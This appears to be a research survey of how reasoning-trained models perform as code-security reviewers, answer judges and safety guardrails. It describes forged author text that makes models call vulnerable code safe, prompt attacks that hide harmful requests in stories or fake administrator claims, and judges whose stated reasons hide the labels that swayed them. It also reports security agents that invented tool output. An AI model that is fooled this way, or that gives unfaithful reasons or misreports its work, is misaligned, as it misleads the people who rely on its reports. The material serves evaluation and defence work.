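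The explanations suggest that the cues changed the verdict without improving the analysis. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the author was a security expert. It named the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more and gave the wrong cause for the other five.

### Flaws that need tracing

The cues changed recall more for some types of flaw than for others. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common types into those with a visible signature, such as a `memcpy` without a length check, and those that can be found only by following values or objects through the code, such as division by zero or use-after-free. The table shows the average change in recall between the two versions of each cue. It separates two framing prompts, the one about delays and breaches and another that asked the model either to confirm that code follows security guidelines or to find violations.

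| Cue | Flaws that need tracing | Flaws with a visible signature |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 17.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Anchor | 16.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Framing, confirm or find violations | 23.2 points | 18.0 points |
| Framing, delays or breaches | 25.7 points | 24.8 points |

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a visible signature gives the model a strong reason to call the code vulnerable regardless of the surrounding text, but that when the code looks mostly correct, the model is less certain and a small outside cue is enough to change its verdict. The figures fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly. Part of the difference may arise because an alarming cue had less room to raise recall for flaws with visible signatures. Under a neutral prompt, models already caught about 91% of these, compared with 79% of the others.

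A model's verdict can be unaffected by these cues even if the model hasn't analysed the code carefully. For example, a model that labels all code containing `memcpy` "vulnerable" would give the same verdict whatever the cues.

### Forged signs of quality

Automated review tools often prompt the model with text that the code's author wrote, such as the title and description of a proposed change. Shahriar and colleagues simulated such a tool and added three pieces of forged text to vulnerable code: the email address of a well-known maintainer, a remark about the problems false alarms cause, and a list of security checks that the code supposedly passed. They measured how many flaws the model caught without this text but called safe with it.

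With all three signs present, Llama 3.3 missed 97% of the flaws it had caught before. The other open models missed 75–93%, Gemini 45%, GPT-5.2 33% and Claude 16%. A detailed warning not to rely on the surrounding text lowered Gemini's rate to 6% and GPT-5.2's to 9%, but raised Claude's to 25% and left Llama 4's at 88%. The comparison was with code that had no such text, so honest descriptions might also have changed some verdicts. The researchers did not test the simplest defence, removing the author's text before asking for a verdict. They note that this would also remove useful information about what the change is for.

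### Labels that model judges follow silently

Companies and researchers often use models to compare two answers, and labels can sway these judges too. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added invented labels to the texts, such as a date or the type of author, then swapped the labels within each pair.

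GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when that answer was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. Neither of the two models tested mentioned a label in its reasons, which referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

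A larger study by the same group, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), extended this to six models and more kinds of label. In judging stories, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards those labelled as recent, and Qwen3-235B by 74 points towards those attributed to educated authors. Labels for the author's gender had little effect. Most judges still hardly ever mentioned the labels. The main exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons when judging factual answers but still shifted by 37 and 32 points in response to it.

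A date can be relevant to the quality of a factual answer, because knowledge improves, but it has little bearing on the quality of a story. The measure may also understate the effect, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The bigger limitation is that these judges are old and were asked to give their choice first, followed by only a brief reason. The results show that such reasons are a poor record of what influenced the choice, but they don't show that a reasoning trace would leave out as much. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting also sway both human and model judges.

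Training to reason seems to make models somewhat harder to sway when they judge answers. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) told model judges that most people preferred the worse of two answers. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, accuracy fell by about 33 points in DeepSeek-V3 and 21 in DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning-trained relative. The paper describes the reasoning models as no more robust, but in its results they had smaller losses in seven of eight comparisons.

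False appeals to authority on factual questions affected the reasoning-trained model less in one pair and more in another. Accuracy fell by about 22 points in DeepSeek-V3 and 11 in DeepSeek-R1, but by 14 in Llama 3.3 70B and 20 in the version trained on R1's traces. Small differences are weak evidence, because that last model scored 37% on unaltered mathematics questions in one experiment and 57% in another. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking judges and found that thinking made verdicts 5–12 points more consistent under such cues in a difficult category of chat questions.

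Reasoning-trained judges may also have a weakness of their own. When Wang and colleagues inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options, the judges became more likely to choose the second. The phrase contains no information about either option, but it resembles what these models write before they change their answers.

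## Does thinking make a better detector of attacks and unsafe text?

Companies that run chatbots often add a *guardrail*, a separate model that reads each message or reply and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Unlike a chatbot deciding whether to refuse, a guardrail judges text it didn't write, and the company can set how strict it is. Nearly all messages are harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

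### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A detector built on a language model can give a score as well as a verdict. The software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "Unsafe" and "Safe" as its next word and scales them to add up to 1. By default, a message counts as unsafe if "Unsafe" scores above 0.5. A company that gets too many false alarms can raise this threshold, but the detector will then miss more unsafe messages. *Recall at a 1% false positive rate* is the share of unsafe messages that the detector catches when the threshold is high enough that it flags at most 1% of the safe ones.

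*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare detectors with and without a reasoning trace. One detector was a Llama model with eight billion parameters and extra training in safety classification. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 40.0% of unsafe messages when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. One per cent of the 99,900 safe messages is 999 false alarms.

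| Setting | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Alarms per unsafe message caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking, 1% false positives | 40 | 999 | 26 |
| Thinking, 1% false positives | 14 | 999 | 72 |
| No thinking, 0.1% false positives | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| Thinking, 0.1% false positives | 4 | 100 | 26 |
| Thinking, default threshold (15.3%) | 77 | 15,285 | 200 |

Accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a detector that called every message safe would be 99.9% accurate.

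The rates behind this example are averages over nine test collections, weighted by size, each with its own threshold. A company has to choose one threshold for all its traffic, so its results could be quite different. But thinking lowered recall in all nine collections. On ToxicChat, which contains real messages from chatbot users, recall fell from 63.0% to 27.3%. On HarmBench it fell from 21.2% to 0%.

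### Confident mistakes

At the default threshold, thinking made the same classifier more accurate, raising its score from 76.9% to 80.6%. It caught 76.9% of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Reducing that 15.3% to 1% means removing more than nine in ten false alarms without losing the unsafe messages it caught, which only works if the false alarms have lower scores than those messages.

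With thinking on, nearly all the scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Without thinking, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong verdicts tended to be less confident, so a higher threshold removed more of them.

The scores helped little once the model had reasoned. If they contained no information about which alarms were real, cutting the false alarms to about a fifteenth would also cut the catches to about a fifteenth, leaving a recall of roughly 5%. The actual recall was 13.8%, which is only a little better.

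Chegini and colleagues also stopped traces after each token and read the score at that point. For one harmless message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the trace went on. The average over all false alarms rose similarly, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of scores across all messages, because it includes only messages that the model ended up flagging, whose scores had to finish high. A likely explanation for the rise is that once a model has written a paragraph arguing that a message is dangerous, "Unsafe" is almost the only word that fits. The score then measures how well the verdict matches the trace, and is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

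Wrong labels may explain some of the lost recall. If one in a hundred messages labelled safe is really unsafe, a detector that flags those messages with high confidence will use up all its allowed false alarms on them.

### Prompted and trained reasoning

Chegini and colleagues ran the same test on models without extra safety training. They told five ordinary models either to give a verdict at once or to write out their reasoning first. They also tested three reasoning-trained models with 32 billion parameters each, and turned thinking off by inserting an empty reasoning trace. The table shows the safety results, again averaged over the nine collections.

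| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, with | Accuracy, without | Recall at 1%, with | Recall at 1%, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | Prompted | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Prompted | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Prompted | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
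| QwQ-32B | Trained | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | Trained | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | Trained | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

Recall at the strict threshold fell in all eight models. Prompted reasoning lowered it by 2 to 18 points, and trained reasoning by 18 to 24. Accuracy fell in two models and rose only slightly in the others, except the weakest, which gained more. So the paper's general claim that reasoning improves accuracy holds only weakly for safety.

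Without a reasoning trace, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced only 63 new false alarms, but the model's overall accuracy fell, so it must have missed more unsafe texts. It had become more lenient, as several models did when they reasoned about whether to refuse a request.

The size of the loss depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a confidence rating, QwQ-32B's recall with thinking on was 16.8%, twice the figure in the table but still well below the 30.6% with thinking off. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Such instructions helped the thinking mode more than the direct mode, but the direct mode remained better overall.

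### Checking an answer against a document

Thinking helped more in the study's other task, deciding whether an answer is faithful to a document. It raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points in the three reasoning-trained models. Recall at a 1% false positive rate still fell, from 51.8% to 39.2% in QwQ-32B, but at a 5% rate that model's recall was slightly higher with thinking.

Results vary widely between the collections behind these averages. On DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic, QwQ-32B was little better than chance without thinking, at 54.7% accuracy. Thinking raised this to 80.4%. On questions about financial documents, thinking raised accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%, and recall at a 5% false positive rate from 19.0% to 53.4%. In these cases, the trace must have supplied something that the direct verdict lacked. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written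 steps help most with calculation.

Chegini and colleagues recommend running both modes and averaging their scores. On a collection of questions about Covid-19, the average gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 70.6% with thinking and 26.6% without. For safety, the combined score in the five ordinary models had about the same recall as the direct mode alone, and slightly less in two of them. Its accuracy mostly matched that of the better mode. Combining the modes therefore restores the recall lost to reasoning, but the company pays for both runs and catches few extra unsafe messages at the strict threshold.

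This remedy needs access to the probabilities of individual tokens. A customer who can't see them has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works much worse. A model tends to reuse a few values, so no threshold separates the cases finely enough. Thinking did help here. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised the average recall from QwQ-32B's stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5%, though recall was zero on several collections.

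### Training guards with and without traces

The accuracy gain of the safety-trained classifier may not apply to other guardrails. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two identical Llama models, with about a billion parameters each, on the same public training data of 127,465 examples, each with a label and a written trace. The model trained to write the trace before the verdict had an F1 score of 81.35%, and the model trained to give only the verdict had 81.42%. When Na made a guardrail write its trace again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

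Chegini and colleagues trained a larger model than Na did and made three passes over the data rather than one, which might explain why only their model became more accurate with a trace. The measures also differ, since F1 does not count messages correctly labelled safe. The two studies agree about strict thresholds, where Na reports that a small classifier that only outputs labels keeps far more recall than a reasoning guard, whose scores cluster at the extremes. The classifier has 395 million parameters, uses about a hundredth of the computation and reached an F1 of 82.90%. Its design also differs from the reasoning guard's, so the missing trace is only one possible reason for its better recall.

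Some newer guards reach a verdict without writing out their reasoning. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates the cases for "safe" and "unsafe" in its internal activations and produces a written version only on request. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts than ARBITER, a guard that writes out its reasoning. The reconstructed text preserved every part of the reasoning in only 72% of examples, so someone reading it to check a verdict may get an incomplete account.

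### Attacks on chatbots

A *prompt attack* is text written to make a chatbot break its rules, for example by hiding a harmful request inside a story or claiming to come from an administrator. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested detectors for the Singapore government's public-service chatbots. They collected 770 harmless prompts from real users, including commands that look like attacks, and generated 159 attacks with an automated tool.

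They prompted each judge to ignore any fictional or academic framing, classify the request, rate the possible harm and challenge its draft before giving a verdict. They then compared judges with thinking off and on. With thinking on, Gemini and Claude models were allowed 1,024 thinking tokens, and GPT models were set to low effort. Thinking lowered the F1 score of every model.

The judges with thinking off still reasoned, because the prompt had them write out these steps. The experiment therefore compares prompted reasoning with a mixture of prompted and trained reasoning. Meincke and colleagues saw little benefit from the same mixture on science questions. A larger thinking budget might also have had a different effect. The judges beat a version that used OpenAI's prompt for this task, which has the model give its verdict more directly. This suggests that some written steps help, but the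 prompts also differ in other ways.

The results also show how much an F1 score can hide. GPT-5.1 had the highest, 87.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash came close with 85.4%. From the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report, GPT-5.1 caught 125 attacks with 3 false alarms, while Gemini caught 146 with 37. Their false positive rates were therefore about 0.4% and 4.8%. On the 100,000 messages in the earlier example, that would mean roughly 390 false alarms for GPT-5.1 and 4,800 for Gemini. (Three false alarms are too few to fix GPT-5.1's rate precisely, and it could be as high as 1%.)

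GPT-5.1's recall of 79% at such a low rate is about twice the best average that Chegini and colleagues measured across the safety collections at 1%. The models and messages differed, so this doesn't show that the structured prompt solved the problem of overconfidence. But it does mean that we can't use the 40% and 14% in the example to estimate what a current commercial detector would catch.

### Comparing two responses

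Thinking helps more clearly when a model picks the better of two responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested small Qwen3 models on this task. Thinking raised the four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and used more than four times as much computation.

Safety questions were the exception. The table compares turning thinking on with leaving it off and giving the model a rubric that describes in detail what makes a response safe.

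| Qwen3 model | Plain prompt | Thinking | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.8% | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| 4B | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

The rubric described a proper refusal and included an instruction to penalise needless refusals of harmless requests. Without that information, a judge has to guess which refusals are proper, and it doesn't learn the policy by thinking for longer. The smallest model scored below chance on these questions with all three methods.

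The gains from thinking are compatible with the losses in *Reasoning's Razor*. A judge that compares two responses needs no threshold and only has to pick the right one, so overconfidence doesn't hurt it. But a guardrail processes one message at a time and has to rank it against thousands of others.

### When the definition of safety changes

A rubric helps only if the judge follows it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026) gave 13 models different definitions of safety and measured how many verdicts changed. One definition allowed any mention of self-harm but banned any mention of sex. Another banned even neutral information on sensitive topics, so a request for resources on self-harm counted as unsafe.

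On 779 prompts in four languages, these definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Leaving out the standard definition made almost no difference to accuracy. The judges evidently applied a definition they had learned in training, which happened to agree with the standard one.

The judges could apply the new definitions better than this suggests. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most of them also followed an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. But when the text was harmful and unrelated to sport, Claude models and a small Cohere model still got 15–45% of the verdicts wrong.

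Some resistance is reasonable, since an attacker might supply a definition under which self-harm counts as safe. But if a company has its own policy, a judge that applies a different one without any indication is a problem, and an accuracy test based on the standard definition won't reveal it. This resistance also helps explain why the Qwen3 rubrics worked. They added detail to a familiar idea of safety, whereas Alloula and colleagues asked the judges to go against it.

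The judges used new facts more readily than they followed new rules. In a set of 194 English prompts containing recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Explaining regional terms in the four-language set had no consistent benefit, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the terms. Each judge could write at most 512 tokens, so it is unclear whether a long reasoning trace would make judges more likely to follow a new definition.

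### Malware and threat reports

Security analysts need more than a verdict of safe or unsafe. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could interpret evidence of an attack. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, ran malicious programs on an isolated machine and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting logs, plus 588 about 45 threat reports. Questions could have several correct options, and a model earned credit only for choosing all of them and no others.

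Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing. They answered 43–53% of the threat-report questions correctly from images of the pages, and scored 5–10 percentage points higher from extracted text. Reasoning-trained models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not have the large lead over ordinary models that they have in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had not been trained to reason about security. This is plausible, but the study compared different models at their default settings, so it can't isolate the effect of thinking.

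The scoring may also make the models look worse than they are. If a question has nine options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, it will get the whole question right only 39% of the time (0.9^9), assuming its errors are independent. An analyst might still find such a model useful, as long as the 10% it gets wrong doesn't include the main sign of the attack.

Later tests gave similar results for effort settings. *CTI-REALM* (2026) measured how well models write rules for detecting attacks. In three successive versions of GPT-5, medium effort scored higher than high effort, and o3 and o4-mini did worse than general-purpose models. The paper suggests that the models overthink and abandon searches that were working. But the best result came from Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort, so more effort isn't harmful in general. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet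 4.5 scored 80.5% on medium-hard malware tasks, while the reasoning-trained o3-mini and DeepSeek-Reasoner stayed below 50%. These tasks required tool use, which is a different skill from writing a long reasoning trace.

The choice of model can matter far more than the effort setting. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested models on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort succeeded on 5.8% of first attempts, while GPT-6 Astra at low effort succeeded on 52.3% and used about 30% fewer tokens.

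## How should a security judgement by a reasoning model be tested?

One set of cases can serve all four tests from the first section: root cause, meaning-preserving changes, vulnerable-patched pairs and dependence on the written steps. For example, a company deciding whether to pay for a thinking mode in code review could collect 100 vulnerable functions with their patched versions and give both versions to the same model under three conditions.

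### Three conditions on the same weights

In the direct condition, thinking is off and the model may write only "vulnerable" or "safe". This limit is needed because models often reason in their answers when thinking is off. The model then identifies the operation and condition that cause the flaw in reply to a second request, so its explanation cannot influence the verdict. In the prompted condition, thinking stays off and the model is instructed to write out its steps before the verdict. In the trained condition, thinking is on and the prompt is plain.

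The difference between the first two conditions measures the value of written steps, and the difference between the last two measures what the trained trace adds to a good prompt. *Beyond True or False* (2026), the revised version of Lu, Zhao and colleagues' study of root causes, comes close to this design with Qwen3-8B but has no direct condition.

The company should report the average number of tokens in each condition. If the trained trace averages 10,000 tokens and the prompted one 500, length alone may explain the difference in results. The company should also count responses that hit the length limit before giving an answer separately from wrong answers.

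Running every case five times makes 3,000 answers (200 functions, three conditions, five runs). The repeats show how consistent the model is, but they don't make up for a small number of cases. If a model gets 30 of 100 pairs right, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

so the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 39%. A five-point gap between two conditions could easily be chance, although comparing them on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

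To test whether the judgement holds when the code is altered but its meaning isn't, the company adds a copy of each function with different names, and perhaps another labelled as safe in a comment. Someone has to check these copies. Even with simple programs, Lu and colleagues had to revise five of their 100 altered versions, which failed to compile or didn't clearly keep their meaning. To test whether the judgement depends on the reasoning steps, the company can corrupt the key fact in a sample of traces, let the model continue, and note whether it corrects the error, ignores it or follows it.

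### Scoring the pairs

A model can flag only the vulnerable version of a pair, both versions, neither, or only the patched one. Here are three invented models on 100 pairs:

| Model | Only vulnerable | Both | Neither | Only patched | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything vulnerable | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
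| Has some skill | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 | 71.5% | 50% | 7% |

The first model catches every flaw and has an F1 score of 67%, but it gets no pairs right. The coin gets 25 of the 100 pairs right, so a score of 25% shows no skill either. It is useful to also count the pairs a model gets exactly backwards, because a guesser gets as many backwards as right. The percentage of pairs right minus the percentage backwards equals recall minus the false positive rate. For the third model, 45% − 2% = 43%, which matches its recall of 50% minus its false positive rate of 7%.

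Patched functions are unusually hard cases because they look so much like vulnerable ones, so the company also needs to test ordinary code to estimate the false alarms in daily use. If a team scans 10,000 functions and has time to investigate 20 false alarms, it can tolerate a false positive rate of about 0.2%. It should compare the three conditions by their recall at that rate, because thinking can raise accuracy while lowering recall at strict thresholds. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of safe code, because even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of safe functions has a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 300 (0.99^300).

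### Grading the cause against an answer key

The verdict and the root cause need separate scores. *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) merges them into one number and grades the reasons by how closely their wording resembles a reference text. A false reason could therefore score almost as well as a true one. For the `store_name` function from the first section, which copies `n` bytes into a 32-byte buffer, the false statement "The code compares `n` with 32 before the copy" has nearly the same wording as the true statement "The code never compares `n` with 32 before the copy".

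Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade explanations against reference accounts that it had also compiled, so they checked those accounts too. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 flaws without seeing GPT-5's accounts, and their conclusions matched those accounts in all 100 cases. They dropped another 80 flaws because the evidence didn't establish a cause.

A company can correct a judge's scores if it knows the judge's error rates, which for GPT-5 were 9% on mismatches and 1.5% on matches. If the judge marks a share m of a model's explanations as matches, the true share is roughly

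0.985m + 0.09(1 − m)

This gives 54% for a model with m = 0.5, a small correction, but 18% for a weak model with m = 0.1, nearly double the judge's figure. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on every model, which nobody has shown. A company that uses a judge this way should have people check a random sample of both the judge's matches and its mismatches for each model being compared.

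A match also means only that the explanation identified the right cause. The judge's instructions allowed different reasoning, so an explanation with a false step could still pass. In daily use there is no reference answer, because nobody knows yet whether the code has a flaw.

### A record that a program can check

Hu and colleagues built VERA, a tool that checks a model's explanation against the code. The model has to fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. For memory flaws, the record is based on a few rules. Each piece of memory is empty, allocated or freed, and allocating or freeing it changes its state. Using freed memory is a use-after-free, and freeing it again is a double free. Losing the last pointer (a stored address) to memory that is still allocated is a leak.

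The record has four parts:

1. The pointers involved, their starting states, and every operation that allocates, frees or uses their memory.
2. The possible paths through the code and, for each path, the operations in order with the state after each one.
3. A finding for each type of flaw.
4. The verdict.

In the earlier cache example, a model relied on an outdated comment and wrongly treated the entry `e` as freed by `cache_remove`. In the structured record, the model has to state this as a change from allocated to freed. VERA uses a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, to list the real operations. The first check finds that the record leaves out both calls to `free` and the use of `e` in `audit_log`. The second finds no operation in `cache_remove` that would justify the change. The third uses a language model to look for assumptions the code doesn't support, and the claim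 about `cache_remove` fails there too.

Five more checks look for undeclared paths, steps in code that can never run, operations missing from the sequence, cases where the model overlooked a second pointer to the same memory, and verdicts that contradict the findings. Programs run most of the checks, but those for assumptions and overlooked pointers rely on a language model. The path check only confirms that each path in the sequence also appears in the record's own list, so a model that invents a path and lists it would pass.

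### Testing the checker with planted errors

Hu and colleagues tested VERA by planting errors, a method borrowed from software testing. They took records that had passed with no serious errors and made one change to each, such as deleting a step, swapping two state changes or reversing the verdict. They then counted how often the right check caught the change, and how often a check raised a false alarm over a record whose planted error was of another kind. For comparison, language models made all the same checks on the same records. The table gives the range over five types of flaw, with errors caught first and false alarms second.

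| Check | VERA | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers and operations listed | 53–68%, 0% | 53–75%, 3–15% | 98–100%, 0–2% |
| Steps missing from the sequence | 59–71%, 0% | 10–44%, 2–11% | 94–100%, 0–1% |
| State changes | 100%, 1–5% | 0–50%, 5–16% | 100%, 0–1% |
| Paths declared | 100%, 0% | 68–75%, 0–3% | 99–100%, 9–26% |
| Verdict fits findings | 100%, 0–2% | 86–100%, 0% | 89–100%, 14–19% |

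The paper concludes that VERA matches or beats a model judge on every check that a program performs. This is true against GPT-4.1, with small exceptions, but Mistral Large did much better than VERA on the first two checks, where it raised almost no false alarms. Most of Mistral's false alarms were on simple bookkeeping, which a program does perfectly. The best auditor would probably divide the work between a program and a model judge.

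Hu and colleagues also report that when VERA found a reasoning error, a model judge reading a free-form explanation failed to report one 86.8% of the time. Another table in the paper implies a miss rate of at most 59–78% per record, depending on the judge, so the 86.8% may count individual errors rather than records.

The larger problem is that nobody confirmed VERA's findings by hand, and the models wrote their free-form explanations separately from the records. If a model fills in the wrong field of a record, the mistake may not appear in its explanation. VERA found fault with at least nine records in ten, which suggests that some of the errors it found are mistakes of this kind. The model judges were no more reliable. They missed most of what VERA found until the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for in the free text, and then they objected to nearly everything. When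 three judges checked the same 3,000 records without such a list, GPT-4.1 and Mistral each reported about 10,000 errors and DeepSeek-V3 reported about 21,000.

Free-form judging therefore looks much worse here than Lu and colleagues' judge did, but the tasks differed. Their judge compared a stated cause with a known answer, which is far easier than finding an error in an argument without a known answer.

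VERA can show an analyst which claims to check, but it can't predict which verdicts are wrong. It flagged a mismatch between verdict and findings in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones, and its other checks were no better at distinguishing the two. These results are evidence against Hu and colleagues' suggestion that analysts could use VERA to filter out false reports.

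### Rewarding connected steps

Lu and colleagues tried to train better reasoning instead of auditing it afterwards. Their method, DAGVUL, makes the model write numbered steps in which every inference must cite the earlier steps it relies on. For `store_name`, such a trace might read:

1. `name` holds 32 bytes. (fact)
2. The sender sets `n`, which can be 0 to 255. (fact)
3. The only upper limit on `n` is the length of the packet. (fact)
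4. `n` can be larger than 32 at the copy. (from Steps 2 and 3)
5. The copy can write past the end of `name`, so the code is vulnerable. (from Steps 1 and 4)

The steps form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops, which gives the method the first part of its name. The researchers first trained small models on about 8,000 examples in this format, then trained them further with two rewards. One came from a program that checked whether every chain of steps led to a conclusion. The other came from DeepSeek-R1, which judged whether the conclusion matched the known cause.

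They tested the result on 57 vulnerable and 57 patched pieces of code. The percentages they report for Qwen3-8B, without naming the type of flaw, imply these counts:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Flaws with the right cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no extra training | 44 | 33 |
| Reward training on ordinary traces | 36 | 31 |
| Connected steps, examples only | 32 | 12 |
| Connected steps, reward for the conclusion only | 33 | 12 |
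| Connected steps, both rewards (DAGVUL) | 33 | 3 |

Rewarding complete chains cut the false alarms from 12 to 3 without losing any flaws. But DAGVUL explained 11 fewer flaws than the untrained model did with a step-by-step prompt. A team overwhelmed by false alarms would accept that trade-off, but one about to release medical software might not.

The results with the type of flaw named are less certain. Lu and colleagues report an F1 of 77.5% for DAGVUL on Qwen3-8B, against 63.9% for the step-by-step prompt. They left out answers without a readable conclusion, and their percentages are consistent with counting only 76 of the 114 answers. If the missing answers on vulnerable code count as misses, DAGVUL's score falls to about 66%. The same method on a Llama model reached 78.9% with every answer counted, so the gain there is more certain.

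Citing an earlier step doesn't make either step true. A model could list "`n` is always below 32" as a fact, cite it correctly and conclude that the code is safe, and the program that checks the chain would accept this even if the fact was false. Over a quarter of the trained Qwen model's answers still contained chains that led nowhere. The format does make a human reviewer's job easier, because the reviewer can start with the facts at the top and stop at the first false one.

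### What a crash confirms

Running the program gives much stronger evidence of a flaw than any argument about it. A test of `store_name` would send a 201-byte packet that begins with the value 200. A sanitizer, a tool that watches memory while a program runs, would stop the program at the copy and report a write outside `name`. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's security team concentrated on flaws that corrupt memory because crashes and sanitizers confirm them objectively. Models can also write such tests. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude, unprompted, wrote a demonstration to prove that one flaw was real.

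The company should run the test itself. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes security agents that misread or invented the output of their tools, which made an unchecked analysis look checked.

A crash doesn't show that the model's explanation for it is correct. The 201-byte packet crashes the program even if the model wrongly attributes the crash to negative lengths. To test the explanation, a programmer can make the repair it implies and run the packet again. If the program still crashes, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

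One packet isn't enough to test a repair. If the programmer rejects every `n` above 32, the original packet no longer causes a crash, but when `n` is exactly 32, the copy fills `name` and the next line writes the end marker one byte past the end. A good test of the explanation therefore includes values on both sides of the limit, here 31 and 32, and normal packets that should still work.

Many security judgements can't be confirmed this way. A missing permission check may never cause a crash, and a test that finds no crash doesn't prove that code is safe. Nobody can run a program to learn whether a request is harmful or a source deserves trust. In those cases, the closest equivalent to a vulnerable-patched pair is two versions that differ in one relevant fact, such as the possible and impossible statistics that Pradhan and Goley put into the same message. People have to agree beforehand on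 what the difference should change in the model's judgement.

### Real flaws, false reports and a backlog

Agents that can search a whole project and run tests find many real flaws. Nie and colleagues put their small model, VulnLLM-R, into such an agent and found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects. Anthropic works on a far larger scale, mostly with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

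This result is far better than the near-chance verdicts in the tests of single functions. But the models are newer and can look at much more code, and the count differs because it shows how often a reported flaw was real, not how many flaws the models missed. The firms had also reviewed only a sixth of the findings, starting with the serious ones, so a smaller share of the rest may be real.

The models were better at judging whether a flaw was real than how serious it was. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that, of 1,752 earlier findings that had been rated high or critical, reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. The people who maintain an open-source project need both judgements to decide what to fix first.

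Maintainers have also received many bad reports. Ding and colleagues describe what happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports to its reward programme were plausible but worthless AI text, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the programme. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers now receive high-quality reports from language models instead.

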